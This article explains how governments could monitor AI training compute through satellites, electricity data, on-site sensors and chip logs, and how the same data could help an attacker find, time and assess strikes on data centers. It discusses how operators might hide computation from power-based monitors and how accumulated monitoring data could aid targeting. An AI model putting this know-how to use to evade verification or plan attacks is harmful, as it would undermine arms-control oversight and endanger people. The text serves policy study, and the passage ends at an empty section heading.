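# Dual-use sensing for monitoring AI training compute and its effect on crisis stability

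## What is compute monitoring, and what does crisis stability mean?

Compute monitoring is the collection of information about the chips, buildings and electricity that developers use to train large artificial intelligence (AI) models. "Compute" means computing power. Researchers have proposed such monitoring mainly for use between states. Two governments that agree to limit AI development, or that only want warning of a rival's next large project, need a way to learn what happens in the other's data centers. The proposals range from satellites that photograph a site to small devices on the chips that report how owners use the chips.

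To confirm that a rival is keeping to a limit, a government has to learn where the rival's large computing sites are, when they run and what equipment they depend on. Much of this information would also help an attacker bomb or sabotage those sites. Sensing that serves both purposes is called dual-use. A state that accepts monitoring therefore has to consider whether the other side's new knowledge would make a first strike more attractive in a confrontation.

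The subject became pressing in late 2026, when AI laboratories began to argue for "pacing", or deliberately slowing progress in the most capable models. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), listed pacing as one of five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The same day, OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence in *People must remain in control of the future* and admitted that it does not know whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Britain's prime minister wants a G20 accord in 2027 and includes independent verification of AI development among his principles, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. President Donald Trump, however, opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders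 agree on human control of military SI*.

### Why computing power

To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and corrects those numbers slightly after each batch. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A single chip would take too long to train a leading model, so developers divide the work among a cluster, a large set of AI chips connected by a fast network. Because the chips must exchange results constantly, developers have usually kept them close together, in data centers with heavy power connections and large cooling plants.

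A lapsed American rule gives a sense of scale. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the federal government any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Companies also had to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip at the time, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, so a cluster of that capacity needs about 100,000 of them. The time that a run takes follows from a simple product:

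training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × time

If the cluster achieves 40 percent of its peak speed, a reasonable assumption for a large run, it reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, had set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which some duty begins. It required only reporting and did not prohibit any run.

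Any fixed threshold for training compute becomes outdated. The largest AI systems of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so an ordinary commercial project can reach a threshold that was set above every existing model two years earlier.

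Compute is the part of AI development that researchers most often propose to monitor, mainly because chips are physical objects. Developers can easily copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but a chip in one cluster is not available to another. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the amount of compute behind a system is among the most reliable indicators of its potential impact. They also argue that regulators can identify, count and track the hardware, and that bottlenecks in the supply chain make this easier. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

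That last claim is the weakest part of the case. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach negotiators about AI, Mark Daley (2026) points out that better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, so a run below the threshold may produce a model that the threshold was meant to prevent. Developers can also add capabilities after training by giving a finished model more computing time for each answer. Daley still defends training compute as a warning indicator for the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and leaves evidence before the model is complete.

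OpenAI would rather base common standards on capability thresholds, using perplexity (how well a model predicts text) together with other tests. Such a standard may suit laboratories that open their models to a common examiner. However, a foreign government can use satellites to observe a building and its cooling plant, but not to measure a model's perplexity. This difference matters a great deal to rivals with little trust in each other.

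### Four uses of the same data

Writers on the subject often use "monitoring" and "verification" interchangeably, and they tend to leave out military uses. The table separates four activities, using the example of a government whose infrared images show that a foreign data center's cooling plant began running at full load on a certain day.

| Activity | What it consists of | What the government does with the images |
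|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Collecting information about what a facility does | Analysts record the date and estimate the heat output |
| Verification | Judging from monitoring whether a party keeps an agreement | Officials compare the estimate with the run that the other side declared for the site |
| Targeting | Finding, identifying and selecting something to attack, and judging the result | Planners mark the cooling units that the cluster depends on, and use later images to see whether a strike stopped it |
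| Enforcement | Stopping or punishing a violation | Ministers cite the images when they impose sanctions or demand that the chips be disabled |

Verification differs from monitoring because it ends in a judgment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Wasil and colleagues assume an opponent who is actively hiding something, and they want detection to be very likely and to come before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. Deciding how much confidence is enough is a political matter. Daley recalls the negotiations of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.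 Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each government chose its number by deciding how much doubt it could accept, not by a seismological calculation.

Enforcement and verification are more closely related than their definitions suggest. Wasil and colleagues treat enforcement as a separate problem and leave it largely to future work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that because compute is physical and can be withheld, a verification system "could be tied to enforcement", and some of the same technology could prevent violations as well as detect them. For example, a chip that reports its own use is a monitoring device, and if it also stops working when a license expires, it gives the license issuer a means of enforcement.

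Targeting and enforcement can also overlap. If a government destroyed a data center to stop a forbidden training run, it would call the attack enforcement, but the attacked state would call it an act of war. The observed state cannot tell from a satellite's orbit or a meter's location which of the four uses the other side intends, so it has to plan for all of them.

### Monitoring with and without consent

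National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it uses without the other side's cooperation. The term comes from nuclear arms control. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives the examples of satellites used to count missiles and radars used to detect forbidden missile tests. The first few nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on these means alone for verification. Baker takes this as a sign that states are relatively open to such monitoring. This is plausible, since a government gives up little by tolerating satellites it could not easily keep away.

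Cooperative monitoring is monitoring that the observed state permits. Wasil and colleagues group its methods by what the state must concede. Some methods require the state to let inspectors visit sites such as data centers, chip factories or AI developers' offices. Others require rules about hardware, such as requiring chips to report their location or send a notice when someone uses them for an unauthorized purpose. An attestation is a device's signed report about its own state, location or use. Much of the technical literature concerns how far one government could trust an attestation from a chip that another government holds.

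The boundary is not always clear. Wasil and colleagues count whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence as national technical means because a state can exploit them without permission, although none is a remote sensor. Monitoring electricity use can fall on either side, since a government could steal data from the grid operator or the two parties could agree to install meters. Baker lists the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network that detects nuclear tests, under national technical means, even though its stations stand on the territory of states that agreed to host them.

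Whether monitoring depends on the host government's consent matters most when relations break down. The host can expel inspectors or disconnect a meter in an afternoon, but the rival's satellites can still observe the site, and the inspectors' government keeps whatever they learned about it. Consenting to monitoring also creates a security risk for the host, because access that proves compliance can expose weaknesses to a rival (the transparency-security tradeoff).

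### Crisis stability

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a confrontation gains by striking first. The economist Thomas Schelling developed much of the current idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which describes how two sides that both prefer peace may still attack because each fears the other is about to.

A little algebra makes the definition exact. Suppose that a government attaches the value N to continued peace, F to the outcome if it strikes first and S to the outcome if the rival strikes first. If it waits, it expects the rival to attack with probability p. Waiting is then worth pS + (1 − p)N, and striking first pays only if

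F > pS + (1 − p)N.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that N = 0, S = −100 and F = −40. The government then gains by attacking only if it thinks the chance of a rival attack is above 40 percent. If better sensors make a first strike more effective, so that F rises to −10, that threshold falls to 10 percent. The rival can do the same calculation and see that the government is now easier to provoke, which gives the rival more reason to attack early itself. But if sensors show convincingly that the rival is not preparing to attack, p falls and waiting looks safer.

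Harack (2026) relies on this second effect in *AI Verification*. He argues that peace lasts as long as it looks preferable to war, and that keeping it that way might require credible evidence that a state is not using its civilian AI resources for military purposes, or not building a superintelligence. He acknowledges that states withhold such evidence because they fear that others will exploit vulnerabilities in their industrial or military systems.

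Arms-race stability, which concerns a slower process than crisis stability, is a condition in which neither side has a strong incentive to enlarge or speed up its programs for fear of falling behind. Improving one kind of stability can weaken the other. If the United States and China could count each other's clusters, neither would have to build against its worst guess about the other, and the race might ease. But counting the clusters would also reveal their locations, which could make a first strike easier. A government that scattered and hid its clusters would make them harder to destroy in a crisis, but its rival would have to guess how many there were.

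The motive for an attack also matters. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In 1981, for example, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating, because Israel feared Iraq might eventually use it to make nuclear weapons. A preemptive attack responds to a threat the attacker believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, while Egyptian troops were massing in Sinai, although historians still dispute whether Egypt was about to attack.

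In the inequality, the preemptive motive to attack grows as p, the chance that the rival is about to strike, rises. The preventive motive grows as N, the value of continued peace, falls. A government that expects to be at its rival's mercy in two years values continued peace less today, and with N at −50 and F at −40 it gains by attacking even if p is zero. Either motive could lead a state to destroy the same data center. It might act preventively, to stop a training run whose product it fears, or preemptively, because it believes that a model already running there is about to direct a cyberattack.

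### A reference agreement

Arguments about monitoring are vague unless they specify what the parties have promised, so Daley describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that is demanding enough to test the ideas. Each side must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips, meaning the chips to which the agreement applies. The agreement forbids a run above this threshold unless its owner has declared it and submits it to monitoring. Daley does not give a number for the threshold.

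Each country's law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified reports of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request access to a site if the evidence pointed to a violation. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. Daley leaves out third countries for simplicity but concedes that a real arrangement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. The two governments have agreed to something far looser, a dialogue and a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

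The agreement does not limit capability. Either side may train a model of any size, provided that it announces the run and lets the other side watch. In return, each side gets warning, which must come early enough for it to respond. The chief danger is breakout, a rapid, forbidden training run that one side means to finish before the other can respond. By the arithmetic above, a cluster of 100,000 older chips needs about a month to perform 10^26 operations, and a larger or newer cluster needs less time. Daley observes that if the secretariat discovers the run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the regime has provided information but no warning.

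The monitors would also acquire collateral information, meaning anything beyond whether the party complies. Daley expects they could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks lie, which facilities support national-security work and how a leading laboratory organizes its training. A military planner could use most of this information.

This argument depends on both governments valuing warning more than concealment, a condition Daley states but does not claim to have established. He thinks it plausible if each expects AI development to continue, if neither believes that a small temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly, and if the possible burden of an emergency effort to catch up outweighs the benefit of hiding one's own work. If a large enough lead would bring a lasting and decisive advantage, the laggard may still welcome monitoring, but the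 leader has no reason to accept it. The agreement is therefore hardest to reach in the same circumstances that give the laggard the strongest motive for a preventive attack.

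## What can sensors reveal about a large training run?

The reference agreement forbids undeclared training runs above a threshold, so a monitor has to estimate how many operations a site has performed. Nobody can count operations from outside the building, so an observer measures something that accompanies computing, such as heat, electricity or traffic between chips, and estimates the number of operations from it. Each step of the estimate adds error. An observer can use sensors outside the fence without permission, but they reveal little about the work the chips are doing. Sensors near the chips reveal more, but they sit in the other side's building, so the observer has to trust that nobody has tampered with them.

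### Optical satellites

The largest AI data centers are easy to see from above. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need more land than 450 soccer fields and enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Optical satellites photograph a site by reflected sunlight, and the detail depends on the image's resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with a resolution of about ten meters, enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Commercial images at 50 centimeters show generators and transformers, and at 30 centimeters or better an analyst can often count the fans on a cooling unit.

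Two case studies in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* show what a trained analyst can learn from satellite images. The first compares dated images of a 100-megawatt (MW) data center under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, the local company Khazna. Khazna said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. In April 2025, Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. What looks like the steel frame was not nearly complete until around August, though the analyst allows that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for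 an initial phase. The second date was much more realistic, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months to build.

The other case is Colossus, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI runs about 200,000 AI chips. The analyst identified three electrical substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about as large as the second, so the analyst estimated that it also supplied 150 MW, which the utility's later announcement confirmed. xAI's permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a chartered airplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

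These successes are modest, because the owners had announced the projects and the analyst only had to check details. Checking a declared site under the reference agreement would be a similar task, but a monitor would also want to know how much computing the site can do. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for this, because it is hard to tell from a picture how many chips there are, what type they are and how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that optical images cannot show the chips, but argues that the images support a rough estimate of capacity.

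Such an estimate usually starts from the cooling plant. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and most large AI data centers remove it with equipment on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the steps behind the research organization's public database of large data centers. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure or count their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. The result gives the IT power, meaning the electricity available to the computing equipment:

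IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

Analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, at one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. From this, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity implied by a permit document.

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates for both were nearly perfect. In other cases, it compared the model's predictions with less direct evidence, such as estimates based on chip counts, and the predictions were 77 to 118 percent of the reference value. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned the model to the reference data. Its wider margin for IT power puts 80 percent of estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Product specifications would allow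 errors of up to a factor of two.

Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. The model also does not cover some standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

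Images can also indicate whether a finished building is in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. On 5 March 2026 one of its buildings had cooling towers, but no water vapor was visible above them and a crane still stood over the roof. On 12 May cars were parked in front, and colored smears on the fans suggested that the blades were turning. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so moving objects leave such smears. The building therefore reached full operation at some point in those 68 days. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in less than half that time. A government with its own satellites could take images much more often, although clouds would still block some of them.

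Finding an undeclared site is harder than checking a declared one. Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from news reports, permits or company statements and then looks for it in images. It estimates that its database covers about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Intelligence agencies have better sources, but they too would have difficulty telling many data centers from warehouses. The Federation's analyst doubts that anyone could reliably identify even very large data centers without some prior idea of where to look.

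### Infrared and radar satellites

Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that surfaces give off, day or night. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because the heat from so many chips is hard to mask. The Federation's analyst expects that roofs, chillers and substations would all show up in thermal images. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a satellite with a thermal resolution of up to 3.5 meters, fine enough to distinguish neighboring buildings.

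A warm roof or a chiller plume is good evidence that a building is operating, while an optical image can only suggest it. Estimating power use from surface temperature is less certain, because sunshine, wind and the type of cooling all affect the temperature. The Federation's study leaves thermal images to future research, and neither it nor Wasil and colleagues give a measured error. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone images to help determine whether a site is running, but a foreign government could rarely fly a drone over a rival's data center.

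Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the echoes of microwave pulses that the satellite sends out. It works in darkness and through cloud, so it could fill gaps in an optical record of a building site. The echoes depend mostly on a surface's shape and material, not its temperature. Radar can therefore show that someone has built a hall or installed large equipment, but it provides little evidence of whether the chips inside are working. The Federation's analyst lists radar as a subject for later work.

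### Electricity data

A utility's meter measures power much more accurately than an analyst can estimate it from a row of cooling fans. The utility's records can also show which day consumption rose and whether it stayed high overnight. The main error comes from converting energy to operations. Wasil and colleagues think that a reasonably accurate energy total would give a rough number of operations, but that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

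Data centers in the United States usually need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators. These permits are public and give the number and capacity of the generators. Owners often buy enough generators to cover the site's peak demand, though Epoch AI warns that this is less and less true of the largest AI data centers. Epoch AI found six estimates of total power for each building at Abilene, from sources including its cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

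A foreign monitor would often have less information, because permit publication varies between countries and even between local governments. Grid records also omit electricity that a site generates for itself, as Colossus did with its turbines. A meter at the gate gives one figure for the whole site, including any buildings unrelated to AI.

### From megawatts to operations

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an observer knows that a site draws 100 MW and contains chips of the H100 class. Cooling and other support equipment also need electricity, so the site draws 1.2 watts for every watt that the computing equipment uses. Epoch AI assumes this ratio for the biggest cloud companies, although the typical ratio is around 1.3, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Each chip, with its share of the servers and network, needs 1.4 kilowatts (kW). Its peak speed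 is 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, and the run achieves 40 percent of that. The calculation then has four steps:

- 100 MW ÷ 1.2 = about 83 MW for computing equipment
- 83 MW ÷ 1.4 kW = about 60,000 chips
- 60,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 = about 2.4 × 10^19 operations per second
- 10^26 ÷ (2.4 × 10^19) = about 4.2 million seconds, or 49 days

If the observer had to estimate the IT power from the cooling plant, Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 would widen the estimate to between 35 and 69 days.

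The computing capacity of each megawatt also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger, with 170 MW of IT power, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives about 199,000 for 237 MW. That is the equivalent of about 480 H100s per megawatt at Horinger and about 840 at Omaha. The illustrative site would take about 74 days to reach 10^26 operations with Horinger's ratio and about 42 days with Omaha's. Satellite images don't show the type of chip or how many racks are occupied. Epoch AI infers the type of chip largely from who owns the site and when it opened, and for Horinger it also relies on a reported figure that about 76 percent of the racks in the area are occupied.

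Even with an exact count of the chips, the observer would not know what they were doing. Developers use chips both to train models and for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. Busy chips can draw similar power in either case, because both tasks consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A draw of 100 MW for 49 days could come from one training run of 10^26 operations, ten separate runs of 10^25 each, or a popular chatbot. If the threshold in the reference agreement were 5 × 10^25 operations, only the single large run would need a declaration.

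Modern training methods further blur the distinction between training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the developer adjusts it according to how well they score, so much of the training run consists of inference. A site may also run several jobs at once for different customers, and Epoch AI often does not know which company uses what share of a building.

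A power figure is more useful for ruling out a large training run than for confirming one. Even at peak speed throughout, which no real run achieves, the 60,000 chips would need about 20 days to perform 10^26 operations. If the site had drawn full power for only a week, an observer who knew the type of chip could conclude that no run of that size had taken place there.

### Inspectors and cameras

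An inspector inside the building can replace several of these estimates with facts. The inspector can work out the site's maximum computing speed by counting the chips, noting their model and checking serial numbers against sales records. The count covers only the rooms that the host opens. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras and seals to monitor nuclear plants between visits, and in a data center they could show whether anyone had added, removed or rewired racks. Chips that report their own location could also help keep the inventory up to date.

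A rack of chips looks much the same to a camera whatever it is computing. Wasil and colleagues note that inspections would probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips also kept logs of their activity. Inspectors could also visit the developer's offices to interview staff and audit the records and code of a training run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests stationing auditors permanently at the organizations of most concern, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Resident auditors would also pick up more incidental information than visiting ones.

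### Instruments beside the racks

A monitor can also install instruments next to the chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists a meter on the power feed, an antenna, a microphone and a thermal camera, which engineers call analog sensors because they measure physical quantities. A monitor could add these sensors to an existing data center, and their readings do not pass through any chip or software that the operator controls. Power has the most direct link to computing because every operation uses some energy, so the total energy limits how many operations the chips can perform.

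The difficulty is that operations do not all cost the same. The energy per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the data and the state of the chip, and the meter records only the total. The same reading is therefore compatible with a range of workloads. Kimpson and colleagues asked how wide this range is when the operator is trying to hide something. They expressed the answer as a fraction:

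β = the most hidden computation that the reading cannot exclude ÷ the declared capacity of the machine

The declared capacity is the number of operations the machine could perform in the same period using the number format the operator declared. Chips work faster in some formats than in others, so β can be greater than 1.

In measurements on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, power readings could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chip's rated capacity (β = 1.16). This figure assumes that the monitor has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran, and in what format. It is a cautious upper limit because it combines several worst cases that may not be possible together. In tests on a real chip, the hidden share reached 0.41.

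More access and more checks reduced β to 0.059. The largest reduction comes from having the monitor repeat the declared work on its own hardware and measure the energy it needs, which lowers β to 0.34. But this helps only if the monitor also knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, and no method of observing that is ready for use. Without the clock speed, β stays close to 1. The remaining reduction depends on assumptions about the kind of work the operator might hide and about the chip's background power draw. Kimpson and colleagues present 0.059 as a case study, not as a general guarantee.

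They also leave open how to extend the limit from one chip to a whole facility. If the same fractions held for the illustrative 100 MW site, hidden work could reach 10^26 operations in about 17 days with a β of 1.16, and in about 11 months with a β of 0.059. The lower β would give a monitor useful warning, but achieving it would require other sensors and deeper access, since a better power meter would not be enough.

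The study covers how much computing took place, but not whether it was training or inference. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the pattern of power use over time might help distinguish the two, because a training run repeats the same steps at regular intervals. Other physical signals may reveal more. Researchers have recovered details of a model's design from the magnetic field around a chip, though nobody was trying to prevent it. An instrument sensitive enough to classify the work could therefore also reveal trade secrets, unless it was designed to keep the raw readings inside the building.

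### Network taps and chip records

A network tap copies the data passing between chips. In a large training run, heavy traffic crosses the whole cluster as the chips exchange results. When a model answers users, a much smaller group of chips usually handles each request. A tap could therefore provide direct evidence of the difference between training and answering users, which a power meter misses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, proposes devices that both sides would examine before installation. The devices would intercept the traffic for analysis inside the site, to check for discrepancies with the declared work.

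Monitors could add some versions of traffic monitoring to existing clusters, but the strongest would need new hardware around the chips. Baker and colleagues say that confirming from the traffic alone that a cluster has run only the declared workload is still an open research problem, and they report no error rate.

The chips themselves could supply the most detailed evidence. A chip could keep a log of its work and issue an attestation of how much it had computed and with what software. Some of the needed security features are already common, including secure boot, which lets a device start only with approved software. Baker and colleagues think that methods built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error.

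That margin depends on whether the log is true, and a compromised chip may produce one that is precise but false. The operator physically controls the chip, and its maker may be from a country that one of the parties distrusts. China and the United States would each have reason to worry about hidden functions in the other's chips. Kimpson and colleagues say that getting trustworthy records from the operator's hardware would require verified monitoring software and tamper-resistant ways to read the records, neither of which yet exists. Owners may also have to replace insecure chips, which would be expensive at a site with tens of thousands of them.

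### Six layers of verification

No single sensor can establish both what a declared cluster is doing and that no other cluster exists. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two similar tasks. Monitors must check that the declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules, by confirming that the declared work is what actually ran and that the resulting model has the required properties. They must also check that there are no undeclared uses at known or hidden data centers. The paper proposes six layers of verification for these tasks, three technical and three that depend on people.

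| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | Logs of what each chip has done | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Physical readings such as power use, together with re-runs of declared work | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers |
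| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Depends on how well participants can lie |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement rather than one of the six, which fits the evidence on what optical images miss.

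In principle, a complete version of any one layer could verify an agreement by itself. Building several helps because each could fail in a different way. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three layers would miss 30 percent of violations. If their failures are independent, all three would miss the same violation only 2.7 percent of the time. If two of them always fail together and the third fails independently, that figure rises to 9 percent.

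Baker and colleagues describe their layers as "largely independent", which may be optimistic in places. A project that employs only a few loyal people would weaken both whistleblower programs and interviews. Network taps and analog sensors would both rely on small trusted computers to analyze their data, so a flaw in those computers could affect both. More layers also produce more false alarms. If each of six independent layers produced a false alarm in 5 percent of years, an innocent state would face at least one in about 26 percent of years. The parties would need some way to settle conflicting evidence before anyone acted on it.

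The scheme also covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and much smaller ones can still matter. Scher cites research finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Even perfect monitoring of large runs could therefore miss the research that lets a later run get more out of the same compute.

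A more immediate problem is that the technology will take time to develop. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could circumvent the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress, while the layers that rely on people could begin with relatively little preparation. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says that none of the main technologies is mature and that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification.

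The Institute recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways of monitoring foreign compute without the other side's help. It gives two reasons. First, devices in declared data centers are of little use if the other side may have a large undeclared one, so someone has to search for hidden sites. Second, if AI advances quickly, governments or companies may want an agreement before the cooperative technology is ready, and intelligence agencies would then have to judge compliance. The Institute wants the agencies to learn where foreign competitors keep large quantities of compute and how they use it, and suggests using intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain.

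This is probably the most practical option for an agreement in the next few years, because it needs neither new chips nor the rival's permission. But it would make the agreement depend on secret evidence that the accused state and third countries could not easily check, and on agencies that also supply information to military planners.

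## Would the same data help a state attack a data center?

An intelligence agency that searches for a rival's training runs can share its findings with treaty officials or military planners. How much the planners gain depends on what they already know and what they want an attack to achieve. A government that wants to punish a rival can hit any well-known data center. But to stop a particular training run, it has to know which cluster the run is on, how far along it is, and whether the owner could finish it somewhere else.

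### The steps of targeting

Targeting has five steps. Planners find a site and then identify its function, because a hall full of chips may be used to train a new model, run a chatbot or store bank records. They judge its value, which depends on how much computing the owner would lose and how soon the owner could replace it. They choose a time to attack, then assess the damage to decide whether to attack again.

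A monitor under the reference agreement would do similar work. It would look for undeclared clusters, check what the declared ones were doing, estimate how many operations they could perform and try to give warning before a forbidden run finished. If the parties agreed to suspend a run, the monitor would also have to confirm that the cluster had stopped. A planner assessing damage after a strike needs to know the same thing.

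The table rates how much each source adds to what anyone can learn from news reports, permits and company announcements. The ratings are rough judgments based on what each sensor can measure, and they assume the devices work and nobody has tampered with them. Declarations are not sensors, but the reference agreement would require one before every large run.

| Source | Finding the site | Identifying its function | Judging its value | Choosing the time | Assessing damage |
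|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical and radar satellites | Little | Little | Little | Little | Much |
| Infrared satellites | Much | Little | Little | Little | Much |
| Electricity records and site meters | Little | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Inspectors and cameras | Nothing | Much | Much | Little | Little |
| Instruments beside the racks | Nothing | Little | Little | Much | Little |
| Network taps | Nothing | Much | Little | Much | Little |
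| Chip logs and location reports | Much | Much | Much | Much | Little |
| Advance declarations of runs | Little | Much | Little | Much | Nothing |

A state with its own satellites can collect the images in the first two rows without any agreement. The high rating for infrared in finding sites is based on researchers' expectations, not published tests. Most of the other sources require the host's consent, and these add the most information about function and timing.

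Devices inside a data center add little to damage assessment because the host would probably disconnect them after an open attack. Covert sabotage is an exception. If the host mistook it for an ordinary fault, the devices would stay connected, and the saboteur could see from their reports how much the cluster had slowed.

### Are large data centers visible anyway?

Monitoring would not help an attacker locate known large data centers, because everyone can already see where they are. *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes data centers as difficult to hide and often the size of small cities. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, list several giant American projects, including an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 13,000-acre one in Montana.

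The objection is weaker for hidden sites. A successful search for undeclared clusters would reveal sites that a military planner could not have targeted before. Chip inventories would help the search, since a large number of missing chips suggests that a hidden cluster exists and indicates how big it could be.

An attacker also can't tell from a data center's address which cluster runs the important job. Daley points out that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. If network taps or chip logs showed what each cluster on a campus was doing, an attacker could concentrate on one cluster.

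Timing matters most to a government that wants to stop a model before its developer finishes and copies it. An outside observer expects the illustrative 100-megawatt site to need between 35 and 69 days to perform 10^26 operations, so even if the observer knows the start date, the run could end at any point in a 34-day window. If chip logs accurate to within 2 percent show on day 30 that the run has completed 60 percent of its declared operations, and the cluster keeps the same speed, the run will end between day 49 and day 51. A government with that forecast can give diplomacy more time, but it also knows the date by which it would have to attack.

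Planners would also want to know how quickly the owner could replace the lost capacity. Developers save partly trained copies of a model throughout a run. If a copy survives elsewhere, an attack on day 40 of a 49-day run leaves nine days of work, which the owner could complete on another cluster of the same size. Without a spare cluster, the owner may have to build one. The same attack could delay the model by a few days or by more than a year. A foreign government would struggle to estimate the owner's spare capacity from outside, but a national chip inventory would show much of it. If the inventory showed plenty of spare chips, an attack might look pointless.

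Even narrow reports can reveal more as they accumulate. Daley argues that a series of attestations, each giving only a total, may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outage records may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. An analyst could combine these reports with satellite images, electricity data, hiring and publications to estimate when a model is due. The monitored state also has to consider what a rival could later infer from the stored data with better AI systems. Governments have another reason to worry because Iraq and Iran were both attacked after disputes over nuclear inspections.

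Daley presents these inferences as possibilities and does not test them. Nobody can yet quantify how much more effective an attack would become. But his argument shows that the skeptic's claim covers only the first of the five steps, and only for sites the attacker already knows.

### The Gulf attacks of 2026

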